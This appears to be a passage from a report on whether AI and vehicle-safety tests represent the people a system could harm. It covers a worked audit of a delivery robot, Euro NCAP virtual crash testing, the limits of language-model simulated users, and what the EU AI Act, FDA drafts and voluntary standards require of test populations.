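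*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends the same shift for groups too small to test statistically. The auditor can examine which features the system uses, how group membership could affect them, and what the organisation has done in practice. This reasoning can miss problems if the auditor suspects the wrong features. Roy and colleagues built a tool to diagnose why a model treated groups differently, and it classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of suspect features, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no warning.

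### A completed audit of the delivery robot

The table below lists the invented results for the robot. Two rows came from the later steps. Clustering showed that five of the nine failures with adults involved people bending down, so the developer recorded 40 new encounters of that kind, and the robot failed in six. The row for children on scooters came from the comparison with the pilot.

The robot meets the overall limit on the raw count, which gives an upper bound of 0.97 percent on its failure rate. Correcting only the mix of encounters with children and the groups' shares raises the estimated failure rate from 0.6 to 0.93 percent and the upper bound to about 1.4 percent. The developer therefore can't yet support either of its claims.

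| Group or situation | Test cases | Share of test ÷ share of encounters | Failures | 95 percent upper limit | Conclusion and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.97 percent; about 1.4 after reweighting | Overall claim not supported |
| Adults on foot | 1,700 | 1.05 | 9 | 0.9 percent | Within the 5 percent limit |
| Adults bending down | 40 new cases | Unknown | 6 | 27 percent | Over the limit, since even the lower limit is 6.7 percent; fix and retest |
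| Children under 10 | 150 | 0.60 | 3 | 5.1 percent; higher after reweighting | Unresolved |
| Children in the dark | 10 | 0.27 | 1 | 39 percent | Too few cases; collect more |
| Children partly hidden | 20 | 0.32 | 2 | 28 percent | Too few cases; collect more |
| Children on kick scooters | 0 | 0 | No data | 100 percent | Untested; add to the list |
| People with a cane or walker | 120 | 1.20 | 0 | 2.5 percent | Within the limit for the tested mix; add cases in the dark and partly hidden |
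| Wheelchair users in daylight | 30, from three people | 1.43 | 0 | 9.5 percent at best | Unresolved; recruit more people |
| Wheelchair users in the dark or partly hidden | 0 | 0 | No data | 100 percent | Untested; no release where these encounters can occur |

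## Can simulated people replace those missing from the tests?

Simulation can supply test cases that would be too expensive, intrusive or dangerous to collect from real people. But simulated people only approximate real ones, so using them to represent a missing group may just replace missing data with inaccurate data. How far an auditor can trust the result depends on what the testers compared the simulation with.

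### Checking a simulated crash against a sled test

In the simulated frontal crashes that Euro NCAP added in 2026 to avoid the cost of crashing more whole cars, the occupants are computer copies of the Hybrid III dummies. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The carmaker shows that its computer dummy behaves like the physical one in standard tests.
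2. It simulates all the required crashes and submits the results at least two weeks before the sled tests.
3. It runs physical sled tests of two of those crashes.
4. Euro NCAP compares the sled readings with the simulated ones.
5. If they don't match, the carmaker may repeat the simulation only if it can show that the sled conditions differed from the planned ones. It may then adjust the starting positions of the dummy, seat and belt, and the crash's deceleration, but nothing else in the model.
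6. If they match, Euro NCAP accepts the simulated results for the other crashes.

For the comparison, the shapes of the main signals must score above 0.5 on an international scale that runs to 1. The injury readings must also satisfy

$$\left|\frac{x_{\text{sled}}}{L} - \frac{x_{\text{sim}}}{L}\right| < 0.30 ,$$

where $L$ is the reading at which the car scores zero. This second check applies only if the sled reading is at least half of $L$.

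That tolerance is wide. For the small female dummy at 56 km/h, $L$ is 42 millimetres of chest compression. If the sled test gives 30 millimetres, a simulated reading of 18 millimetres still passes the comparison, even though only the simulated reading would earn full marks.

*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, reports pilot tests on two cars. The simulations reproduced the movements of the head, chest and pelvis fairly well. In the first car, simulation and test disagreed most on the head injury reading for a small woman driving at 56 km/h. The rating relies on simulation alone for that case. The rating's sled test at that speed puts the small female dummy in the passenger seat, where there is no steering wheel, so a model could pass the check and still be wrong about the driver.

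The laboratory also couldn't place the seat belt on the small female dummy where the simulation had it, because the belt settled differently against the dummy's breasts. Simulations matched physical tests poorly for the legs in both cars and in three Chinese pilot studies, and Euro NCAP has left leg injuries out of virtual testing for now. Simulation therefore can't yet help with women's higher risk of leg injury.

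### Random checks in far-side crashes

In the frontal procedure, carmakers know in advance which two crashes they will have to reproduce on a sled, so they could tune their models to those two. In far-side crashes, where the impact is on the side away from the driver, they don't know which crashes will be physically tested when they run their simulations. The carmaker simulates two main crashes and several variants at other angles. Under the rules that Euro NCAP (2026) published in July, the organisation then picks one main crash and one variant at random for physical testing, and one must be a collision with a trolley and the other with a pole.

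The score comes from the simulations, and the sled tests only check them. If the simulations fail that check, Euro NCAP scores just the two main crashes from the sled results, and the car can earn at most 6 of the 10 far-side points. The carmaker therefore has a reason to make every simulation accurate.

But the far-side simulations all use the mid-sized male WorldSID dummy, so the random checks support claims about crash angles and not about body sizes. Klug and colleagues expect that by 2029 random checks will also cover the frontal tests, where body size does vary.

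### Human body models

A human body model simulates a person's bones and tissues rather than a dummy, so it could represent people for whom no dummy exists. Carmakers must submit such simulations in 2026 to be eligible for full marks in the virtual frontal tests, but the results do not affect the score. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulation for Frontal Impacts* (2026) explains that the models predict the body's movement well but are not yet a standard instrument for predicting chest injuries. Some of the simulations place the model where a person of its size would probably choose to sit, rather than in a standard dummy position.

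Laboratories also can't check these simulations directly. As Klug and colleagues point out, a laboratory can repeat any simulated dummy crash with a real dummy, but it can't put a living person through a simulated human's crash. Euro NCAP has to rely on earlier comparisons with cadavers.

Euro NCAP's *Qualification Procedure for Human Body Models* (2026) scores each point on a simulated curve by its distance from the average cadaver response. Points within one standard deviation score 1, points beyond two score 0, and the rest score in between. The minimum required score on one version of this measure ranges from 0.10 for a medium-speed blow to the abdomen to 0.88 for some movements of the head and hip. Euro NCAP acknowledges that the minimums mainly reflect what current models can achieve, and it aims to raise them by 2029.

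So far the procedure covers only an average man, 175.3 centimetres tall and weighing 77.3 kilograms, with a tolerance of 5 percent. He is almost the same size as the original Hybrid III dummy. Reshaping the male model to represent an 80-year-old woman would repeat the mistake of the scaled dummies unless researchers also checked it against data from older women.

### Cars designed around a dummy's arm

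When engineers design for a stand-in such as the WorldSID side-impact dummy, a slight change in its arm position can double the deflection of its top rib. The deflection rises when the arm lines up with the rib and presses on it in the crash.

Euro NCAP's *WorldSID 50th Arm to thorax loading* (2026) reports that manufacturers responded with measures that lift the dummy's arm above the rib, and that the problem influenced their side airbag designs. Lifting the arm makes the reading lower and more consistent, but may do nothing to protect a person. Ellway and colleagues note that the dummy's ribs are wider than a human's at that height, which may contribute to the problem, though experts have not agreed on its cause.

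Since January 2026, a carmaker has been able to ask for a different assessment of the top rib. It must declare the problem before the test, simulate the dummy with and without the arm pressing on the rib, and use a human body model to show that a real arm would not add to the load on the ribs. If Euro NCAP accepts the evidence, the car loses points for the top rib only if that rib deflects by 50 millimetres or more. The other two ribs still count in full.

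This change is sensible because it removes a reward for lifting the arm. But it relies on human body models for a judgement about the chest, where Euro NCAP trusts them least. Still, showing that an arm presses on a rib is easier than predicting whether the rib breaks.

A better computer copy of WorldSID would not have prevented the problem, because it would also have copied any fault in the dummy's arm. *Virtual testing developments of the LS-DYNA® WorldSID 50th dummy model* (2023) describes three stages of certification for such a copy, from basic requirements through tests of the neck and lower spine to a sled test of the whole dummy. A model that passes all three is a good copy of the dummy.

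### Language models as users and patients

To simulate a chatbot user, a tester gives a language model a goal and often a persona, such as an anxious patient with little schooling who has just left hospital. The model writes the first message, the system under test replies, and the two continue until the task ends or they reach a limit. A program or an AI judge then grades the conversation. The studies of chatbots and people in crisis simulated suicidal teenagers this way. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses the same method to test language models that explain discharge instructions, with simulated patients who differ in personality, education, health literacy and memory of their medical history.

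Simulated users are cheap, and a tester can rerun the same case after every change to the system. They also avoid some ethical problems. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that medical schools already have students practice with actors to avoid putting patients at risk, but that actors are expensive to recruit and train. Nobody should try out an unproven chatbot on a 14-year-old who is planning suicide, so without a simulation, that case may realistically go untested before release.

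Privacy rules make simulation attractive but also hard to check. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compares simulated patients with actors because conversations with real patients are often difficult to obtain. A language model that passes this comparison has only been shown to talk like an actor playing a patient.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The best comparisons between simulated and real people come from customer service, a much safer setting. In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer requests, such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

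In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too polite and too alike, and they tended to give all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, while people pushed back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. Simulators also rated the service too favourably.

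The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators are now fairly old, but newer ones won't necessarily be much better, because outside OpenAI's models, greater general ability did not reliably make a model a better simulator. Four models specially trained to behave like users or other people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

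The index can also hide a poor match with a particular group. For each behaviour, it compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the overall human rate $H$:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Suppose half of users complain in 5 percent of conversations and the other half in 25 percent, so the overall rate is 15 percent. A simulator that complains in 15 percent of conversations would score a perfect 100 against all users combined, but only 50 and 75 against the two halves separately.

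In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with several groups of people. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, averaging 50 percent. People in four countries then tried the same tasks with the same agent. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American English.

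| Participants | Agent's success rate with them | Average error of the simulation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 percent | 11.7 |
| US, African American English | 39.4 percent | 20.3 |
| US, African American English, 55 and over | 33.4 percent | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2 percent | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7 percent | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5 percent | 15.6 |

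The simulated average of 50 percent was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 17 points too high for older speakers of African American English. The second group had only 22 people, but the difference between the two dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A developer who relied on the simulation would have missed the customers the agent served worst.

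The errors on individual tasks are probably smaller than they look. The researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs, and the agent may have failed some tasks all five times partly by chance. Some of its improvement on those tasks with real people would therefore have appeared even if the simulated people had behaved like real ones. This can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew on the same tasks.

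*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results from 909 conversations on maths tutoring and document writing. When simulators received a profile of a user's background and writing style, their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. This helps in deciding which of two assistants is better, but it doesn't show that either is good enough, because a simulator that rated every assistant too highly by the same amount would have the same correlation.

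### Personas that sound like outsiders

Giving the simulator a persona from the missing group may not make up for that group's absence. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. Text on the internet seldom states who wrote it. When a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, the writer is often someone else talking about blind people, so a model given that label may learn to imitate outsiders.

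To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people and four language models, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures to compare which set of answers each model's answers resembled more.

When asked what life is like for the group in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. The models showed no such bias towards outsiders when judging whether a message was offensive, so the problem depends on the task.

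The models' answers also varied less within each group than real people's did. For each question, the researchers sorted 100 answers into five categories, and the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Raising the models' randomness setting made the answers more varied, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers varied as much as people's. Prompting with a typical name instead of a label such as "Black woman" often made the answers more realistic for Black men and women, but did not remove the problem.

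These models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expected the faults to persist in newer models trained in the same way. The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were uniform, which suggests that flattening, at least, has persisted. Flattening is a serious fault in a safety test because the person at greatest risk is often unlike the typical member of their group.

### When simulator and system share a blind spot

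A simulator can't test a system on something missing from the simulator's training data. Suppose teenagers have a new slang term for self-harm that appears in neither the simulator's training data nor the chatbot's. The simulated teenager will never use the term, so the chatbot will pass without being tested on it. If the grader is a similar model, it will have the same gap. Using a simulator from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it, because developers train on much of the same public text.

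Consistent results can give false confidence. When Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as both agent and customer, success rates varied less between runs than with any other simulated customer. They suggest that similar models may give more stable evaluations, though they ran each combination only three times. Changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Differences like this show that the result depends on the simulator, but simulators could also agree and still be wrong about people.

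Generated images carry the same risk. The developer of the delivery robot could fill its empty cell with 300 generated pictures of wheelchair users in the dark. If the robot's vision system recognised all of them, the usual calculation would put its failure rate below 1 percent, but only for the kind of picture the generator makes. If the generator and the vision system both learned from photographs of standard hospital wheelchairs, the generator may not produce low sports chairs and the vision system may not recognise them. Another 30,000 pictures would narrow the statistical margin without correcting this. Darkening real photographs of wheelchair users is safer, because at least the people and chairs are real.

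### Which decisions a simulation can support

Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stop taking insulin, and a real person could plausibly have written the same messages, the developer has found a fault even if the simulated user isn't typical. A test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety until someone has compared the simulated users with the people they represent.

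| Decision | Check against real people |
|---|---|
| Look for new kinds of failure | Someone who knows the group confirms that the messages are plausible |
| Choose between two versions of a system | Real users from each group rank earlier versions in the same order |
| Estimate a group's failure rate | Members of that group complete a random sample of the same cases |
| Release a system that could seriously harm the group | The above, plus real cases of the most dangerous situations wherever testers can obtain them safely |

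For the third decision, a small human sample can correct the simulator's errors. Let $\bar h_n$ be the failure rate in $n$ cases with real people, $\bar s_n$ the simulator's failure rate in the same cases, and $\bar s_N$ its rate in a much larger set of $N$ cases. A standard estimate from survey statistics is

$$\hat r = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar s_N - \bar s_n) .$$

With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, this estimate is about as precise as one from a test with $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same case. Testing 50 real people then gives the precision of testing about 98 if $\rho$ is 0.7, but only about 55 if it is 0.3. The correlation has to be measured in the group in question, so the method can't be used without real people from that group.

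AI developers could also follow Euro NCAP's sequence. A developer would finalize its simulator and submit the simulated results for every group. An outside auditor would then choose some groups and cases at random, recruit real people for them, and reject the simulated results if they differed from the real ones by more than a preset limit. The limit should apply to each group separately and be tighter than Euro NCAP's 30 percent.

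The auditor can't recruit people in crisis in the same way. Adults who have recovered could judge whether the simulated messages resemble what they would have written, and clinicians could compare the messages with conversations that patients have agreed to share. Wang and colleagues' method could also show whether the simulator sounds more like people with the condition or like outsiders imitating them. These checks can justify using the simulation to find and fix faults, but they can't establish how often the chatbot would fail people in crisis. A claim about that rate would need evidence from carefully monitored use.

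Some groups have left too little data for even these checks. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, so a model trained on online text has little evidence of how these people would phrase a question. A developer can still simulate such groups, but should list them as untested until some of their members have used the system.

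## What do laws and standards require of AI test populations?

Depending on the product and the country, a developer that finds an untested group may have to describe the gap, fix it, or keep the system off the market, or may have no legal duty. Most of the rules define representation by the people a product is intended for, who can be far fewer than the people it could harm.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

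The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for biometrics, hiring, education and migration, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. The data for these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* (text as amended in July 2026). The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups "in relation to whom" the developer intends the system to be used.

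These duties apply to training, validation and testing data. In the Act, "validation data" means data used to tune a model, and "testing data" means data used to assess the finished one. Evidence for a release decision is therefore mostly what the Act calls testing data. If a high-risk system is developed without training a model, the duties apply only to its testing data.

The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as that use requires. A company selling a model like CheXzero, trained on data from one Boston hospital, to rural clinics in Portugal would need data that reflect those clinics' patients and machines.

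Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take appropriate measures against them. They must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article sets no minimum number of cases for a group and no maximum failure rate. Developers may meet the standard with several datasets combined, which makes it easier to add a small collection for a missing group, but combined totals can hide empty cells, as they did in the delivery robot's test.

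Article 9 requires developers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.

The phrase "in relation to whom" can include some people who never use the system, such as a suspect in a police face search. It fits less well when a system harms someone by accident. Cars fall mostly outside Article 10 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle law. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because distressed teenagers use it.

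Article 10 also does not bind anyone yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

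Once the duties apply, a developer may not lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU if its data don't meet the requirements. Authorities can order the system's withdrawal and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. But for most stand-alone systems, the developer carries out its own assessment before release, so an outside authority might not question the choice of test population until after the system has harmed someone.

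### The FDA's drafts on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what companies should submit for devices that use AI. As a starting point, the validation data should sufficiently represent the "intended use population". "Validation" here means checking the finished device, as it usually does in medicine.

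Companies should describe the patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity, height, weight, disease severity and disease subtype. They should also report the equipment and clinics that supplied the data. The FDA generally considers a single clinic insufficient, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, because otherwise a model can pass by relying on features specific to a scanner or hospital that appear in both.

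Under the draft, a company should submit its plan for analysing subgroups and the results. The draft warns that good performance in some groups may hide poor performance in others. But a subgroup needs enough patients for adequate statistical power only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the company should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from it.

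Reporting results by subgroup leaves much of the coverage problem unsolved, because a subgroup may be too small to show whether the device works worse for it. Suppose a device detects 90 percent of cases of a disease overall, and 24 of 30 cases among women over 75. The detection rate for these women is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 92 percent. Because that range includes 90 percent, neither the FDA nor a doctor could tell from this result whether the device worked worse for them. A company also needs less evidence about a group if it makes no claim about that group, even if doctors will use the device on its members every day.

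If a device performs poorly in a subgroup, the FDA may narrow its intended use. This protects patients if doctors can recognise who falls outside the limits and have an alternative. It is a bad remedy for a device that works poorly on dark skin, because patients with dark skin would go without the device while the company could keep selling it for everyone else. Narrowing the intended use also makes the test population look more representative, even though no patients have been added.

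Under the draft, companies that lack demographic data altogether should explain why, justify relying on the study anyway, and describe how they have controlled the resulting risks. This exception could matter a great deal, since very few cleared AI devices come with information on race or ethnicity.

Two other recommendations address problems that a larger sample would not solve. For devices that help doctors interpret images, the FDA usually relies on studies comparing doctors' performance with and without the device. Such a study could reveal the kind of harm Groh and colleagues found when general practitioners took advice from a fair algorithm. A company that uses synthetic data must explain how it generated the data and why they suit the purpose, so it can't simply generate patients for a subgroup that has none.

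#### Skin tone and pulse oximeters

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, another draft from January 2025, is much more specific because researchers had already found that the devices can overestimate blood oxygen in Black patients. It recommends a laboratory study of at least 150 healthy people, in which researchers lower their blood oxygen and compare the device's readings with blood samples. MedTech Dive reports that the draft recommends having at least a quarter of participants in each of three skin-tone groups. In a study of 150, that means at least 38 people with the darkest skin tones, up from a minimum of two in the 2013 guidance.

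Researchers would compare each participant's forehead with the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale and also measure skin colour with an instrument. The FDA notes that the scale is not a proxy for race. Measuring skin tone directly is better than using race here because pigment affects the light that the sensor reads, and people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

The study's healthy volunteers don't fully represent seriously ill hospital patients, who may have poor circulation as well as low oxygen. Laboratory testing can safely cover a wide range of oxygen levels, but evidence from patients should supplement it. For devices intended for children under 12, the FDA recommends separate blood samples from children, because a sensor that fits an adult's finger may not fit a child's.

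Under the FDA's draft, an oximeter that performs comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement saying so on its package, and the FDA would list it publicly. The agency also recommends that makers of oximeters already on sale collect new data, which it intends to review within 30 days if only the label has changed. Hospitals could choose a device from the list, but the draft would not force untested older devices off the market. It also excludes oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA does not review before sale, although people worried about their health may use them at home.

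#### The status of the drafts

As of early October 2026, the FDA had neither finalised nor withdrawn either draft. Both are non-binding and marked as not for implementation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the AI guidance on its second-priority list and described the pulse oximeter guidance only as under construction. Both have since moved up. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the AI guidance is a top priority for fiscal 2027 and that pulse oximeters are in the second tier. The FDA publishes second-tier documents only if it has the resources, so the pulse oximeter guidance may take longer, even though the problem with pulse oximeters is better documented.

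The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI in medical devices, and in August 2026 it requested comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). A medical chatbot would need test patients who describe symptoms in different ways, but the AI draft's list of patient characteristics doesn't include this trait.

#### Voluntary recommendations for health datasets

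*Tackling Algorithmic Bias and Promoting Transparency in Health Datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes recommendations on health datasets published by STANDING Together, an international project with more than 350 participants. Under these recommendations, those who assemble a dataset should document who is in it, how they sorted people into categories, and who is missing and why. Those who use the dataset should identify groups at risk of worse outcomes in the setting where the system will operate, and then test the system on those groups.

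This division is useful because a hospital that publishes X-rays can't foresee every product built from them. The developer chooses the product's purpose, so it has to decide which omissions matter. The recommendations are voluntary and don't set a quota for each group. A developer can disclose a serious gap and still release the product.

### Automated vehicles

Vehicle rules cover bystanders more fully, but they tend to specify a situation and not the range of people in it. UN Regulation 157, a 2020 rule for automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 kilometres an hour. That is walking pace, so the requirement doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind another vehicle. The limited test is easier to defend because the rule was written for roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not enter, but the rule would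 be a poor basis for approving a robotaxi in a city.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Those standards developed around equipment and crash protection, and do not require companies to test driverless systems on any particular population of pedestrians. NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports and on its power to investigate defects and order recalls. It can use that power to take a dangerous system off the road, but usually only after the system has proved dangerous in traffic.

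UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Koopman, Widen's co-author, led much of its drafting. The standard prompts developers to consider many hazards and kinds of road user, including vulnerable people, but it sets no number of test cases or maximum failure rate for each group. An assessor can reject an argument that ignores wheelchair users, but companies could meet the standard with very different amounts of evidence about them.

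### General-purpose models

Leading AI developers have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on harms that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold doesn't depend on who the victims are. Tests for these capabilities usually represent an attacker, which is sensible when the threat is to everyone.

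Thresholds defined by weapons or cyberattacks leave out harm to particular users. If a developer's tests show that a model responds badly to minors or people considering suicide, that result does not cross such a threshold. Unless another release rule covers it, the result is not scored in the release decision.

Outside assessors could look for such gaps if their contracts allow it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with four organisations, each with an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An assessor whose scope is sabotage or cyberattacks will not necessarily check whether a child-safety test contains messages that resemble a 14-year-old's. The developer and assessor would have to include the test population in the scope.

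The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary but adds a promise of audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without checking whether the procedure left anyone out, so the standards should require both checks.

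### Finding a missed group after release

Monitoring can find people whom the tests missed if the records describe them. US law requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. These reports must include the patient's age, sex and weight if the maker reasonably knows them, but they need not include skin tone. Thousands of reports about inaccurate oximeters might therefore not show that the errors vary with skin tone.

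A useful incident report would record:

- who was harmed, including age band, relevant disability and whether the person was a user or a bystander
- the situation, such as darkness or a partly hidden view
- the version of the system and what it did
- the injury or other harm, and how serious it was
- which of these facts are unknown, so that nobody reads a blank field as "no disability"

Even perfect reports give only the number of harmful events. To compare groups, an analyst also needs their exposure:

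$$\text{rate for group } g = \frac{\text{harmful events in group } g}{\text{encounters with group } g}$$

Suppose the delivery robot has a million encounters after release and injures 24 adults on foot and six wheelchair users. If the street survey was right, adults on foot account for 810,000 of those encounters and wheelchair users for 15,000. The injury rates are then about 3 and 40 per 100,000 encounters, so wheelchair users face more than 13 times the risk, even though fewer of them are injured.

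National crash databases offer a model for collecting the missing data on people who were not harmed. US investigators study a sample of crashes and record both injured and uninjured people. Omitting uninjured people can distort a comparison, as the coding error in NHTSA's 2023 analysis did. An AI developer could likewise keep a random sample of ordinary encounters and describe the people in them using the same categories as its incident reports. With records of failures alone, the developer could not calculate how often each group was safe.

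Sometimes the records themselves include a measure of exposure. Noh and colleagues, for example, compared drivers with their passengers, so they did not need to know how far men and women drove. A robot's developer could compare how close the robot came to different people at the same crossing. Near misses are more common than injuries, but the developer would need to show that near misses predict injuries for each group.

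Monitoring is slow to detect rare harms and harms to small groups. If the robot injures a wheelchair user once in 10,000 encounters and meets 15 wheelchair users a day, the developer would have to monitor it for about five and a half years to have a 95 percent chance of recording one injury. A fleet in 100 similar cities would have as many encounters in about 20 days, which is a strong argument for pooling records. But a larger fleet also exposes more people to the risk while the developer waits for evidence.

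### Describing a gap, fixing it and withholding release

| Text | Describe the gap | Fix the gap | Withhold the product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Required | Required if the gap prevents compliance | Required if the data fall short | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Recommended, with subgroup results | FDA may request more information | FDA may refuse the device or narrow its intended use | Draft advice within a binding review |
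| FDA draft on pulse oximeters | Recommended, partly on the label | New studies recommended | No automatic withdrawal of older devices | Draft advice |
| STANDING Together | Recommended | Recommended | No power to do so | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Expected in the safety case | Fix it or justify the remaining risk | Only if a company or regulator requires conformity | Voluntary |

A description of the test population is most useful to people who can act on it, such as a hospital that can buy a different device after reading that nobody tested the first one on children. Pedestrians can't use a robotaxi's documentation to avoid encountering it. Regulators therefore have a stronger case for withholding release when the untested people are bystanders, when the possible injury is severe, or when users can't tell that they belong to an untested group.

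Withholding a product also harms people if it would have helped them. A skin-cancer detector that works on light skin could save lives while its maker collects images of darker skin. Limited release may be reasonable if doctors can enforce the limit and the maker has a deadline for filling the gap in its data. Without a deadline, the maker has little commercial reason to finish.

### Vague wording, cost and privacy

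Developers can fairly object that "sufficiently representative" doesn't tell them when to stop collecting data. A fixed number for every product would be worse, because a hiring tool and a cancer detector differ in who is at risk and how badly they can be hurt. Regulators would do better to follow the pulse oximeter draft and, once they know the cause of a problem, specify the trait to measure, the number of people to test and the comparison to make. For less familiar products, they could require the developer to state its own maximum failure rate and show how many cases support it. An outside assessor could then challenge those figures.

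The cost of testing is a serious objection for small companies. The proposed oximeter study needs 15 times as many participants as the 2013 minimum, and each has to give blood samples. Regulators could fund shared test collections, as long as they kept some cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them. They could also let companies reuse old results when a change doesn't affect the relevant part of a device, as the FDA already does for some oximeter changes. If a company still can't afford evidence about a group that its product could seriously injure, the people in that group bear the risk.

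European privacy law gives special protection to details such as ethnicity and health, which can make it hard to learn who is in a test. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act removed a paragraph of Article 10 on using such data to detect bias and added a reference to a new Article 4a. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments extend the legal basis for some of this processing. This weakens the claim that privacy law forbids auditors to check. But where nobody has collected these details, developers will still need volunteers who agree to supply them, because patients are not obliged to do so. For incident reports, an age band and a note such as "used a wheelchair" will often be enough, without a birth date or medical history.
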